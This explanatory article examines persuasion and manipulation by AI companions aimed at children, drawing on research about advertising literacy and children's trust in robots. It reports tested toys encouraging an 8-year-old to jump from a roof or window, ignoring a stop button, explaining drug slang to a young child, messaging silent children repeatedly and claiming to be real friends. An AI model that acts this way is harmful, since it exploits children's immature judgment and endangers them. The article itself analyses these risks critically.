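# Limits on persuasive behavior by AI companions designed for children

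## What child companions are and what counts as persuasion

An AI companion is a conversational AI system, in an app, a toy or a robot, that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship. Companions for children keep a record of what a child tells them and present themselves as friends. Most parents say they want such products for learning. But a product that holds so much of a child's attention can also change what the child believes, wants and does, and lawmakers and child-safety groups have begun to debate how it may do so. "Child" here means someone under 13, "teenager" means someone aged 13 to 17, and "minor" means anyone under 18.

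### Toys, robots and chat characters

Child companions come in three forms. A talking toy is a plush animal or doll with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) mentions stuffed animals from the company Curio that talk with children as young as three. A social robot combines speech with gaze, gesture or other social signals. A chat character has no physical body, only a picture on a screen, and users can customize it on services such as Character.AI and Replika.

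Much of the detailed information about toys and robots comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Researchers at this US nonprofit, which rates media for families, tested two soft toys (Bondu and Curio's Grem) and a small robot, Miko 3, using accounts that gave ages from 6 to 13. Because the testers were adults probing three products, the findings show what the products can do but are much less informative about how often an ordinary child encounters that behavior.

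Suppose a child tells a talking toy about a bad dream. The microphone picks up the sound (some toys listen all the time for a wake word), and speech recognition software turns it into text. The toy's software sends the text over the internet to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. It also sends a persona prompt, a standing instruction that the child never sees, which might tell the model to play a cheerful dragon, use short sentences and avoid violence. It may add notes from stored memory, such as the child's name and what the dog did on Tuesday. The dragon seems to remember because of these notes, since the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The model produces a reply, filters screen it, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

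Some of the toy dragon's charm comes from the AI model it runs on, and the toy maker adds to it. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), notes that developers already tune these models toward an appealing character.

Any of these steps can go wrong. When a tester described sitting down next to Miko 3, the robot mistook the remark for a song title. Bondu explained the cannabis slang "420" to a tester whose account listed an age of 6. Common Sense Media blames companies for training the model on adult internet text first and adding a child-safety layer afterward, which misses some material.

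The company usually keeps earning money after the sale. Some of the toys would not work until the testers had entered credit card details for a trial subscription, and some cap free use at 30 hours a month or add virtual coins and gems. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, an essay on teenagers and companions in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that users who become more attached spend more time with the product and are more likely to pay for an upgrade or respond to advertising. This gives the company a financial interest in the child's affection, though it doesn't force the company to manipulate anyone.

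Many minors use general chatbots rather than products built for companionship, and definitions differ on whether those chatbots count as companions. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, defines companions as chatbots designed for personalized, emotionally engaging interaction. Knox and colleagues include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The evidence on use favors their wider definition. JCOTS cites a 2025 UK survey in which 79% of teenagers had used a companion, with ChatGPT the favorite. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who seek emotional support from AI use a product marketed for companionship.

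Design still matters. JCOTS also reports a study of simulated adolescent mental health emergencies in which general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. A company that sells a talking bear knows that children will talk to it, so a regulator can ask more of that company than of one whose users are mostly adults. The age on the box isn't enough to establish who the audience is. Common Sense Media found toys labeled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged 3 to 8.

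### How many children use them

Most surveys ask about chatbots in general, and the results depend heavily on who answers. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports what US parents said in May 2025 about a child aged 12 or under. Two surveys from 2026 asked minors themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, covers 1,211 in the same age range. There is little evidence on the youngest children beyond a remark in Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025) by the research director behind an August 2024 survey of parents, who said that use of AI under age 5 was "a pretty small percentage".

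| Age | Has used an AI chatbot | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | no figure | – | – |
| 5 to 7 | 3% | parents, May 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| 8 to 10 | 7% | parents, May 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| 11 to 12 | 15% | parents, May 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| 9 | 36% | minors, 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 11 | 55% | minors, 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 13 | 73% | minors, 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
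| 9 to 12 | 58% | minors, March 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| 13 to 15 | 71% | minors, March 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| 16 to 17 | 77% | minors, March 2026 | Common Sense Media |

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the rule evidently stops few younger children. Parents reported use by 15% of 11- and 12-year-olds, while 55% of 11-year-olds reported using chatbots themselves. Part of that gap is a year's growth in use, and part is probably parents not knowing, since Pew asked them to answer "as far as they know". For children under 8 or 9, the surveys rely only on parents' reports, so the real share could be well above 3%. The two 2026 surveys also differ somewhat on 9- to 12-year-olds, with 58% in March and "nearly half" in October. The October report counts use in free time, which may leave out schoolwork.

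Using a chatbot is very different from having a companion. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives the best-known figure for companion use, 72% of US teenagers. In Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, the researcher Jacqueline Nesi cautions that this figure may be too high if teenagers counted any chatbot. Surveys that ask narrower questions report lower figures. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of US teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. In the UK, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

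AI companions raise the hardest questions for the youngest children, the group with the least data. The most prominent figures cover buying and ownership. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) reports that 49% of US parents of children up to age 8 had bought an AI toy or were considering one. A British Standards Institution poll, covered in The Independent's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device* (2026), found that half of those aged 16 and under owned an AI-enabled toy or learning device, a much wider category than companion toys such as talking bears. Neither figure shows how many four-year-olds talk regularly with a companion made for them, or for how long.

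### Persuasion, manipulation, nudges and dark patterns

Persuasion is the use of communication to try to change what someone believes, wants or does. A toy is persuading a five-year-old when it says that brushing keeps teeth from hurting and suggests trying it tonight. The child gets a reason and can still say no.

Manipulation influences someone by bypassing their judgment or exploiting a weakness in it, often while hiding its purpose. For example, a toy might tell a five-year-old that it will cry all night unless they brush their teeth. The aim is good, but the threat works only because a child that young may believe a toy can cry.

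A nudge technique is a design feature that steers users toward the option the designer prefers. A story app might show "Another story!" as a large bright button and "Good night" as a small gray one. If the button styles were reversed, the app would still be nudging the child, but toward bed.

A dark pattern is an interface design that impairs a user's ability to choose freely. For example, the Miko 3 robot began playing a nursery rhyme that the tester had not asked for. The tester pressed the stop button twice, and each time the robot suggested checking with a grown-up and then resumed the song. Common Sense Media classifies this as a technical failure, and probably nobody planned it. But JCOTS argues that design features can pose risks whether or not the developer meant to manipulate or deceive, and the developer's intention makes no difference to a child who can't stop the song. Because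 most of a companion's interface is talk, a dark pattern may also be something the companion says.

The line between persuasion and manipulation depends on the listener's age. An adult who hears that a toy will cry recognizes a joke or a sales trick. A young child has less persuasion knowledge, meaning knowledge of who tries to persuade, why, and by what tactics. Because the child's judgment is still forming, the same words can sway the child without being recognized as a joke or a trick.

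### Two rules that are too simple

A rule against all persuasion would stop a companion from warning, comforting or teaching a child. A tester whose account gave an age of 8 told the Miko 3 robot about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. It should have tried to persuade the child not to jump and explained why. Comforting a child who is afraid of the dark also means changing what the child believes and feels, and so does teaching. Limiting the companion to neutral information would not help much, because choosing which facts to mention also steers the child. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), a report on a poll of 1,004 parents of children up to 8, found that many wanted this kind of influence, hoping that AI toys would help their children learn or encourage good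 behavior.

The opposite rule is that whatever a parent permits is fine. This requires parents to know what they are permitting, and mostly they cannot. Only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys report that the toy has said something inappropriate, and another 33% are unsure. Common Sense Media rated 27% of the outputs in its tests as unsuitable for children. Comparing these figures slightly exaggerates how much parents miss, because the testers were looking for problems. But the tools meant to keep parents informed worked badly in the same tests. Alerts arrived late, and words were missing from the transcripts without explanation. In the poll, 56% of parents did not want an AI toy to serve as a companion, yet the tested toys used the child's name, recalled earlier conversations and called themselves friends.

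Better dashboards for parents would solve only part of the problem. A fully informed parent might welcome a toy that cries to get a child to brush their teeth, because it works, but the child would still be deceived. Parents can decide whether to allow the toy in the house, but their permission doesn't make its crying a legitimate reason for the child to brush.

Both rules fail because they ignore how the influence works. A better limit has to specify the tactic and account for whose interest it serves. JCOTS similarly advises lawmakers to target design features rather than content.

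### What a television advertisement cannot do

The familiar form of commercial persuasion aimed at children is the television advertisement, which ends after half a minute regardless of how the child reacts. A companion can respond to the child, giving another reason after a "no" or asking another question after a silence. When a tester with a stated age of 6 ignored Bondu, the toy sent several follow-up messages to restart the conversation.

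A companion also adapts to one child. Everyone watching a channel sees the same advertisement, and even the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that needed regular attention, followed a fixed script. According to Issues in Science and Technology, current companions can bring up personal details from months earlier and adjust their style to the user's emotional state. Unlike earlier advertisers, a companion could store a child's fear of being left out and use it to persuade that child.

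Psychologists call an emotional bond with a character or figure who cannot return it a parasocial relationship. A child's love for a cartoon bear is the standard example. Unlike the bear, AI companions can claim to return the child's affection. Miko 3 told a tester that their chats "make me so happy", and Bondu insisted "I'm real as your friend" when a tester worried about overuse. In a Vodafone poll of 2,000 UK 11- to 16-year-olds, reported in The Independent's *Expert advice for parents worried about their child using AI chatbots* (2026), 31% of chatbot users agreed that the chatbot was akin to a friend. A quarter of US minors who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI told Common Sense Media that it sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do.

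There is little good research on whether these abilities make a companion more persuasive than an advertisement, or by how much. JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features generally cause emotional harm.

Much of the dispute over AI companions for children concerns five behaviors: selling things to the child, prolonging a conversation the child was ready to end, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child, and encouraging the child to confide in the companion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the US law on collecting personal information online from children under 13. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code (also called the Children's Code) is a data protection code for online services that under-18s are likely to use.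 All three predate talking toys with language models, and some US states, including New York and California, have since passed laws specifically about companions.

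## When children recognize that someone is trying to persuade them

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied how children learn to recognize persuasion, nearly always by showing them television advertisements. Their research indicates roughly what children can recognize at different ages, but it gives much weaker support to the common assumption that a child who recognizes persuasion can also resist it.

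### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Much of the vocabulary comes from consumer research on adults. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Friestad and Wright describe persuasion as an interaction between an agent, who wants to influence someone, and a target, who also has goals. The target draws on knowledge of the topic, the agent and persuasion itself. A textbook chapter, *Persuasion and attitude change*, describes persuasion knowledge as beliefs about the agent's goals and tactics, the thoughts or feelings through which a tactic works, whether the tactic is effective and appropriate, and the target's own goals in responding.

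When people recognize something as a persuasion tactic, they interpret it differently. Friestad and Wright call this a "change of meaning." Suppose a toy dragon tells a six-year-old that it feels sad without the volcano game. The six-year-old believes the dragon is sad. The child's twelve-year-old sister, who knows the game costs five dollars, recognizes this as a sales pitch and may trust the dragon less from then on.

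Children who recognize persuasion can respond well to it without refusing. *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, a journal article on adult consumers, describes persuasion knowledge as helping people respond in ways that serve their own goals. A child might know that a speech about toothbrushing is meant to persuade and brush anyway, because clean teeth are a good idea. Researchers who count only refusals as successes would score that child as a failure.

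*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) says that the persuasion knowledge model has grown in importance since 1994. But Friestad and Wright mainly explained how adults deal with marketers, and a young child starts without most of the beliefs on the list.

### Four steps and their ages

| Step | Approximate age | Ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an advertisement from a program | 4 to 5 | noticing differences in length, sound or tone |
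| Recognizing selling intent | 7 to 8 | taking another person's perspective |
| Recognizing persuasive intent | from about 8, and still a minority at 11 to 12 | reasoning about what one person wants another to think |
| Using the knowledge to resist | no agreed age, probably into the teens | self-control, and remembering to apply the knowledge |

The *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004), written for the American Psychological Association (APA), gives the fullest account of how children begin to recognize persuasion. Most children under 4 or 5 describe a commercial as if it were a scene in the show. When they start to tell the two apart, they rely on surface features, such as commercials being shorter or funnier. Announcements like "We'll be right back after these messages" mostly don't help, probably because they look and sound like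 the program around them.

Recognizing selling intent means understanding that someone else wants to make the sale. In a role-playing experiment with Sesame Street characters, preschoolers understood buying well before they understood selling. This makes sense, since a four-year-old has wanted toys but has never needed to sell them. Children this age try to persuade people, sometimes from age 3, but not with much subtlety. In another experiment that Wilcox and colleagues describe, 6-year-olds could not describe themselves favorably to improve their chances of joining a team.

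Persuasive intent is harder to recognize because it concerns the child's own thoughts. The child has to think something like "they want me to think this cereal is fun". Developmental psychologists call this second-order reasoning, which means thinking about what one person thinks about another person's thoughts. Most children understand by about age 4 that a person can believe something false, but second-order reasoning usually becomes reliable between 6 and 8. Even then, the child must also conclude that a message from someone with an interest in the outcome is likely to be biased and deserves some doubt.

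Deborah Roedder John's review *Consumer Socialization of Children* (1999) places these changes within three broad stages. In the perceptual stage, from about 3 to 7, children judge products and advertisements by what they can see, and mostly from their own point of view. In the analytical stage, from 7 to 11, they can compare several features at once and consider what an advertiser wants. In the reflective stage, from 11 to 16, they think about the social meaning of products and the reasons behind particular tactics. John also writes that between roughly 7 and 11, many children can apply what they know when reminded but otherwise forget to.

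### Why the ages depend on the test

The classic interview study is Robertson and Rossiter's *Children and Commercial Persuasion* (1974). Rossiter's dissertation from the same project, *Children's Susceptibility to Television Advertising* (1974), reports a final sample of 289 boys in first, third and fifth grade at five Catholic schools in the Philadelphia area. Interviewers spoke to each boy alone, used open questions and accepted "don't know" only after repeated probing. About 53% of first graders, 87% of third graders and 99% of fifth graders attributed some persuasive intent to commercials.

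Those figures are based on a lenient standard, so they are less reassuring about children over 8 than they look. Rossiter also scored the answers for full understanding, which required going beyond the boy's own point of view. Only 15%, 24% and 32% of the boys in the three grades did so. Many of the remaining answers would probably count today as recognizing only selling intent.

An open interview also requires a child to put an abstract idea into words. To address this, Rossiter used parents' education as a stand-in for the boys' verbal ability. Controlling for it lowered the correlation between age and recognizing persuasive intent only from .33 to .32. But six-year-olds speak less fluently than ten-year-olds regardless of their parents' education, so this control can't rule out that the younger boys knew more than they could say.

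In *Do Kids Know What TV Commercials Intend?* (1980), Donohue, Henke and Donohue tried to test children's understanding without relying on language. They showed a cereal commercial to children aged 3 to 6, then offered them two pictures, one of a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket and one of a child watching television. About 80% chose the supermarket when asked what the commercial was meant to get them to do. If that showed an understanding of persuasion, the interview studies had put the age at which children develop it several years too late.

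Children could have picked the right picture without recognizing an attempt to persuade them. With two pictures, about half would be right by guessing, and a child could also choose the supermarket picture just because it showed cereal. Macklin repeated the test in 1985 with four pictures, and about 80% of children aged 3 to 5 chose wrongly, roughly what guessing would produce. Wilcox and colleagues cite two other failed replications.

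Macklin's result doesn't show that interviews are reliable, though. Seven-year-olds who struggle to explain what advertising is for do noticeably better when they can point to a picture of the answer. *Young children's knowledge of television advertising* also questions the Piagetian practice of assigning each age one stage of understanding, and separates implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which a child can put into words. But Ali (2008), in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet*, also arrived at an age of about 7 or 8 using nonverbal tests. Pictures can reveal knowledge that interviews miss, but they haven't shown that preschoolers understand persuasion.

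*Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising* (Carter, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) measured recognition of selling intent and persuasive intent separately in 594 children, aged about 4 to 12, at ten primary schools in Perth, Australia. The children watched a McDonald's commercial, chose pictures to show what television advertising was for, and discussed it in groups of three or four. On both measures, a majority recognized selling intent by age 7 or 8, rising to 90% at 11 to 12. Only 40% of that oldest group showed awareness of persuasive intent.

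This result is the most useful one on the question because it explains much of the disagreement over ages. Researchers who accept "they want you to buy it" as sufficient find that most 8-year-olds understand advertising. Most 11-year-olds don't meet the standard if they must also recognize that the advertiser is trying to influence their feelings or beliefs. The group discussions could have inflated the verbal scores, since a child can repeat a friend's answer, so they are unlikely to have made the 40% figure too low. However, the figure comes from only one commercial, for a very familiar brand.

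Other interviews had similar results. In work by Oates, Blades and Gunter, none of the 6-year-olds, a quarter of the 8-year-olds and a third of the 10-year-olds described advertising in terms of persuasion, according to *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review from the Advertising Association, the UK advertising industry's trade body.

Children come to understand particular tactics later still. *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011) compared children aged 8 to 12 with adults and found that understanding improved steadily with age, with a marked rise around age 10. Children generally understood why an advertiser hires a celebrity before they understood why an advertiser demonstrates the product, so even within one medium there is no single age at which a child understands persuasion.

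### Recognizing persuasion and resisting it

In the Philadelphia interviews, understanding commercials seemed to protect children. Among first graders, 64% believed all commercials and 54% wanted all the products in them. Among fifth graders, the figures were 9% and 6%. Boys who understood commercials better believed them less, liked them less and wanted fewer of the products, with an overall correlation of –.30.

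But older boys differ from younger ones in many ways besides their understanding of commercials. When Rossiter controlled for age and grade, the correlation fell to –.15, and the variance explained fell from 9% to about 2%. Understanding still weakly predicted skepticism among boys of the same age.

The project also measured boys' choices by asking them to pick toys and games five weeks before Christmas and again one week before, with the year's heaviest toy advertising in between. In another paper from the project, *Children's TV Commercials* (1974), Rossiter and Robertson reported that the boys who understood commercials best, and so had stronger defenses against them, at first chose fewer advertised toys. Four weeks of commercials largely eliminated that difference, and an AI companion can keep talking to a child for much longer than that.

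In *The Effects of Playing an Advergame on Young Children's Perceptions, Preferences, and Requests* (2007), Mallinckrodt and Mizerski looked for the same protection in advergames, which are free video games built around a brand. About 300 Australian children aged 5 to 8 took part, some of whom played a game for Froot Loops cereal. Those who played were more likely to prefer Froot Loops to other cereals, and understanding the game's persuasive purpose made no clear difference to the effect. Few of these young children knew much about persuasion, so the experiment can't show that a well-informed 12-year-old would be just as easy to sway.

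Studies across a wider age range also cast doubt on the idea that recognizing persuasive intent protects children. *The Effects of Food Marketing on Children's Preferences* notes that many authorities consider under-eights more susceptible to advertising because they don't recognize its intent, but that little direct evidence supports this. In that experiment, food commercials shifted the preferences of younger and older children alike. Livingstone and Helsper reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 review, *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?*, and suggested that different tactics work at different ages. Bright colors and a catchy song may be enough at 5, while a 14-year-old may respond to a clever argument or the promise of fitting in. Some experiments do find that children who grasp the persuasive intent of a food advertisement like the food less, but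 this protection is too inconsistent across settings to rely on.

In a 2005 analysis that drew on general research into cognitive development, Moses and Baldwin distinguished having a concept from being able to use it at the right moment. By 7 or 8, many children have the concepts needed to understand an advertiser's intentions. To use them while watching an ad, a child must keep "they want me to buy this" in mind, keep attention off the exciting parts and hold back the wish for the toy. These skills, which psychologists call executive functions, continue to develop through adolescence. On this account, an 8-year-old can correctly explain an ad's purpose in an interview and still beg for the toy it advertises.

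*Reconsidering Advertising Literacy as a Defense Against Advertising Effects* (Rozendaal and colleagues, 2011) takes the argument further by distinguishing knowing about advertising from applying that knowledge, and both from a general attitude of distrust. Advertising for children appeals mostly to feelings, and Wilcox and colleagues report that its most common strategy is to associate the product with fun and happiness rather than to give facts about it. A child absorbed in a funny cartoon has little reason to think about the sponsor, and little spare capacity to do so. Rozendaal and colleagues therefore suspect that distrust may protect children better than knowledge, because a feeling of "ugh, an ad" takes almost no effort.

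If children forget to use what they know, reminders should help. Brucks, Armstrong and Goldberg found in 1988 that 9- and 10-year-olds came up with more arguments against commercials when a cue had first made them think about advertising. This is also a problem for the age findings, because an interviewer who asks children what commercials are for gives them such a cue, and they don't get one when they watch at home. The wording of a reminder matters too. Fewer than one in four children from kindergarten to second grade understood "some assembly required", but more than twice as many understood "you have to put it together".

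Some persuasion may influence children without their consciously judging it, in which case reminding them that someone is trying to persuade them would have little effect. Wilcox and colleagues describe a study in which children still felt positively about a product a week later, even though they had forgotten the advertisement. A UK literature review, *Appendix J Commercial Messages research*, concludes that advertising may influence children whether or not they can tell it apart from other messages.

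### The dispute over age 8

The APA task force, Wilcox and colleagues, called advertising to children below 7 or 8 inherently unfair because it takes advantage of their inability to recognize persuasive intent, and recommended that government restrict it. The FTC had already considered banning all television advertising to young children in the late 1970s, citing the same kind of research, until Congress, under industry pressure, threatened the agency's funding.

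Some of the disagreement is over whether the cutoff is too high. A 1997 meta-analysis by Martin pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of .37 between age and understanding of advertising's intent. Understanding therefore tends to increase with age, but age leaves most of the variation between children unexplained, so many 6-year-olds will understand more than many 9-year-olds. Wilcox and colleagues object that Martin mixed studies of selling intent with studies of persuasive intent. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own conclusion, because they concede that too many studies test only whether a child knows that an advertisement is meant to sell something. They also concede that even this understanding is usually rudimentary at 8.

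Other critics think the search for a cutoff age is misguided. Nairn and Fine, in *Who's messing with my mind?*, challenge the practice of judging fairness by the age at which children acquire enough persuasion knowledge. ChangeLab Solutions' *Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing*, a policy memo, calls this the search for a "magic age" and argues that implicit persuasion requires a new idea of fair marketing. If an advertiser can make children like a brand without their thinking about it, even a 12-year-old who can explain what persuasion is has little protection.

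This criticism weakens the use of the task force's report to treat advertising as fair from age 8, but not its use to argue that advertising to younger children is unfair. The unfairness argument is that exploiting someone who cannot recognize what is happening is wrong, whether or not younger children are easier to sway, and there is strong evidence that most 5-year-olds cannot recognize it. The task force itself said that the upper age limit of this special vulnerability was still unknown. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code avoids relying on a single age cutoff by dividing under-18s into five age bands.

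### From commercials to conversation

Almost all of these ages come from research on television, and they seem too low for other formats. *Children's Recognition of Advertisements* reports that young children are far worse at recognizing advertisements on a web page than on television. In Ali's research, most 6-year-olds missed advertisements on web pages, although children as young as 4 can tell a television commercial from a program. Web pages have no break or jingle to signal that an advertisement is starting. In advergames, the boundary between advertising and content is even harder to see. An and Stern (2011) found that only one of their 8- to 11-year-olds knew enough to recognize a game's commercial purpose.

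Influencers build an online following and often earn money by recommending products to it. Children often trust and admire them, according to an overview from the reference publisher EBSCO, and this personal bond can make persuasion harder to judge. In Friestad and Wright's terms, what the child believes about the agent, here the influencer ("she's nice and she likes the same games as me"), competes with what the child knows about persuasion. A companion that calls itself the child's friend could produce the same conflict. How children decide which speakers to believe would then matter as much as what they know about advertising.

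The task force's report describes an early version of companion selling on the Barbie website. A girl played a game that asked about her favorite clothes and activities, then suggested which Barbie doll would make a good friend for her. To recognize this as selling, she would have to realize that a company wrote the questions to recommend a doll. With a talking toy like the dragon, a child must likewise think about what the company wants, since the dragon itself has no use for five dollars.

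Children first learn to recognize persuasion as selling, at around 7 or 8, but much of what a companion might try to get from a child isn't a purchase. Bondu, for example, sent message after message to a tester who had gone quiet, without trying to sell anything. An 8-year-old who has learned that commercials are meant to sell things may not recognize that a toy is designed to keep the conversation going. Recognizing that requires an understanding of persuasive intent, which only 40% of the oldest children tested in Perth showed, even though they were watching an undisguised McDonald's commercial.

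Conversation also uses up attention. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarizes work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that adults need spare mental capacity to infer a persuader's motives. People who played the customer in a sales encounter were less suspicious than people who observed it, unless the motive was obvious. A child answering a toy's questions is in the customer's position and has less spare capacity than an adult.

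*The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2026 policy brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, reports, based on a 2025 handbook chapter by Xu and colleagues, that children participate less actively in conversations with AI systems than with people. With AI, they are less likely to challenge an answer, clear up a misunderstanding or spot an error. A child who doesn't question a wrong fact may not question a sales pitch either, but that is an extrapolation, because noticing an error and noticing a motive are different skills.

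Exposure to persuasion alone probably won't teach children to recognize it. In Rossiter's data, boys who watched more television for their age understood commercials no better than other boys did, and viewed the commercials slightly more favorably. In later research, Wilcox and colleagues also found that heavy viewers were no better at recognizing persuasive intent. It is uncertain whether companions differ. Unlike a commercial, a toy can answer when a child asks "why do you want me to get that?", and an honest answer might teach the child something.

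The television experiments cannot show how children respond to a persuader that talks back. In a direct test, children of several ages would get the same recommendation, some from a commercial and others from an AI companion they had used for a month. Researchers would then separately measure whether each child recognized the attempt to persuade them, who they thought was making it, and what they chose.

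## How much children trust robots and talking devices

Children learn most of what they know by being told. A seven-year-old, for example, believes that dinosaurs are extinct because reliable people said so. Psychologists call this trust in testimony. Even preschoolers are choosy about whom they trust, and a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, explains that they monitor the people they learn from. For more than a decade, researchers have also tested this selective trust with robots as the teachers. Robots can respond to children, so these experiments are closer to conversations with an AI companion than the advertising research is.

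### Believing a device and trusting it as a partner

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes competency trust, the belief that a robot is capable or reliable, from social trust, the belief that it will keep its word. For example, a child might believe what a toy dragon says about volcanoes (competency trust) or expect it not to reveal who broke the lamp (social trust). Researchers usually measure competency trust by seeing whose name for an object a child accepts, whether the child follows a robot's instructions, or how helpful the child finds the robot. They measure social trust by what the child will disclose to the robot, or whether the child thinks it could keep a secret.

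The distinction matters for persuasion because a companion doesn't become an authority on which game to buy by being right about volcanoes. But children may not separate the two kinds of trust. Stower and colleagues describe a possible halo effect, in which a good impression of one kind improves the other. Companies design companions to seem very nice, and Young (2020) notes in *What makes a good robot teacher?* that young children put more trust in claims from people who seem nice.

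### The selective-trust experiment

Selective trust is a child's choice of which informant to believe. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, presented a version of the standard selective trust test that used robots, and Young describes the experiments they published in 2020. A group of 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between two small humanoid robots, one purple and one orange. She asked the robots to name familiar things, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot was always right and the other was always wrong.

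Next, the children saw objects they had no name for, such as a plastic blob, and said which robot they would ask about each one. The robots then gave different made-up names (one said "gobi", the other "danu"), and the child decided which was correct. Because the names were invented, the child couldn't know the answer and had to choose which robot to believe. The researchers also varied which color of robot was accurate, so a preference for one color can't explain the result.

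The three-year-olds preferred the robot that had been accurate. Brink and Wellman also asked the children how much the robots could think and choose for themselves, a quality they call psychological agency. Children who attributed more agency to the robots were more likely to favor the accurate one.

Another 47 three-year-olds took the same test with two faceless machines that looked like plastic sea urchins. The machines had the same robotic voice, but they didn't interact with the woman, and a hand pulled a string to make them speak. These children noticed which machine had been right, yet they did not consistently trust it afterward. One reading is that three-year-olds treat accuracy as a lasting trait only in things that seem to have a mind. But the machines differed from the robots in several ways (no face, no conversation, a string), so the test can't show which difference mattered.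 A voice assistant in a plain speaker falls between the two, because it has no face but does hold a conversation.

A robot can also gain a child's trust without first showing that it is accurate. In *Young children treat robots as informants* (Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, 2016), 17 children aged 3 to 5 at a preschool near Boston spent about six minutes with two furry dragon robots controlled by hidden operators. One robot looked at whoever was speaking. The other moved about as often, but at random times, and gazed around the room while other people talked. Neither had made a mistake. When an unfamiliar animal appeared, 14 children chose to ask the attentive robot what it was called. The robots then gave conflicting names. Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's answer, three accepted the other's, and three didn't answer or insisted on a name of their own.

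The children liked the two robots equally well, so liking alone doesn't explain the attentive robot's advantage. The figures are uncertain because there were so few children, and the 11-to-3 split narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is still worrying, because a robot can look at the speaker without knowing anything about animals. A companion can be attentive at every moment, so it could always have this advantage.

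In both experiments, children had to choose between two machines, but a child at home usually has only one. In *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow therefore gave each of 120 children aged 3½ to 5½ a single informant, either a Nao robot or a person. The children rejected new words from a robot that had been wrong earlier, but not from a person who had been. In their 2024 paper, summarized in Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, this difference appeared only among the younger children. Preschoolers can evidently distrust a machine because of its past mistakes, and the youngest may be stricter with machines than with people.

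PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes a seemingly conflicting experiment, in which children chose a robot more often than a person when both had been reliable. Younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older ones leaned toward the human. The two findings are compatible if young children initially favor robots but lose trust in them faster after a mistake. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) tested how preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust in a play partner, and found no substantial difference between a human partner and a robot. Together, these experiments don't support a general claim that children trust robots either more or less than people.

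### Whether human-like behavior increases trust

Companies often give companions human qualities such as a name, a personality and feelings. To measure the effect of these qualities, Stower and colleagues pooled 20 studies with 52 measurements of trust or liking. In each study, they compared a more human-like version of the robot, or an actual human, with a more machine-like version. When they analyzed the two kinds of trust together, human-like qualities were associated with lower competency trust, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and had no significant effect on social trust. They suggest that a robot that seems human may raise expectations it can't meet.

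A company shouldn't conclude from this that a friendly manner is harmless. When Stower and colleagues analyzed competency trust by itself, the estimate changed direction and was no longer significant. They also counted a robot's errors as a human-like quality, along with warmth, because earlier research had found that people see robots that make mistakes as more human. Most of the studies were also far too small. The two-group studies of social trust had 34 children on average, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the meta-analysis estimated, so a finding of "no significant effect" is very little evidence that there is none. A dependable test would need around 490 children in each group.

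In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) avoided some of this confusion by changing only the robot's description. Across three studies, they showed 287 US children aged 6 to 9 pictures of robots that differed only in color. They described one robot as able to think, remember and choose ("mind"), another as able to feel happy, sad or loving ("heart"), and another as able to feel hunger and pain ("body"). Two of the studies also included a robot with none of these abilities.

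In the better-controlled of those two studies, 96 children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. The robot with no abilities averaged 0.99, the heart robot 1.62 and the mind robot 2.02. Feeling love doesn't make anyone more likely to be right, so the heart robot's score looks like a halo effect. Part of the gap may reflect how bad the robot with no abilities sounded, since the children heard that it "cannot do any of the things that you can do".

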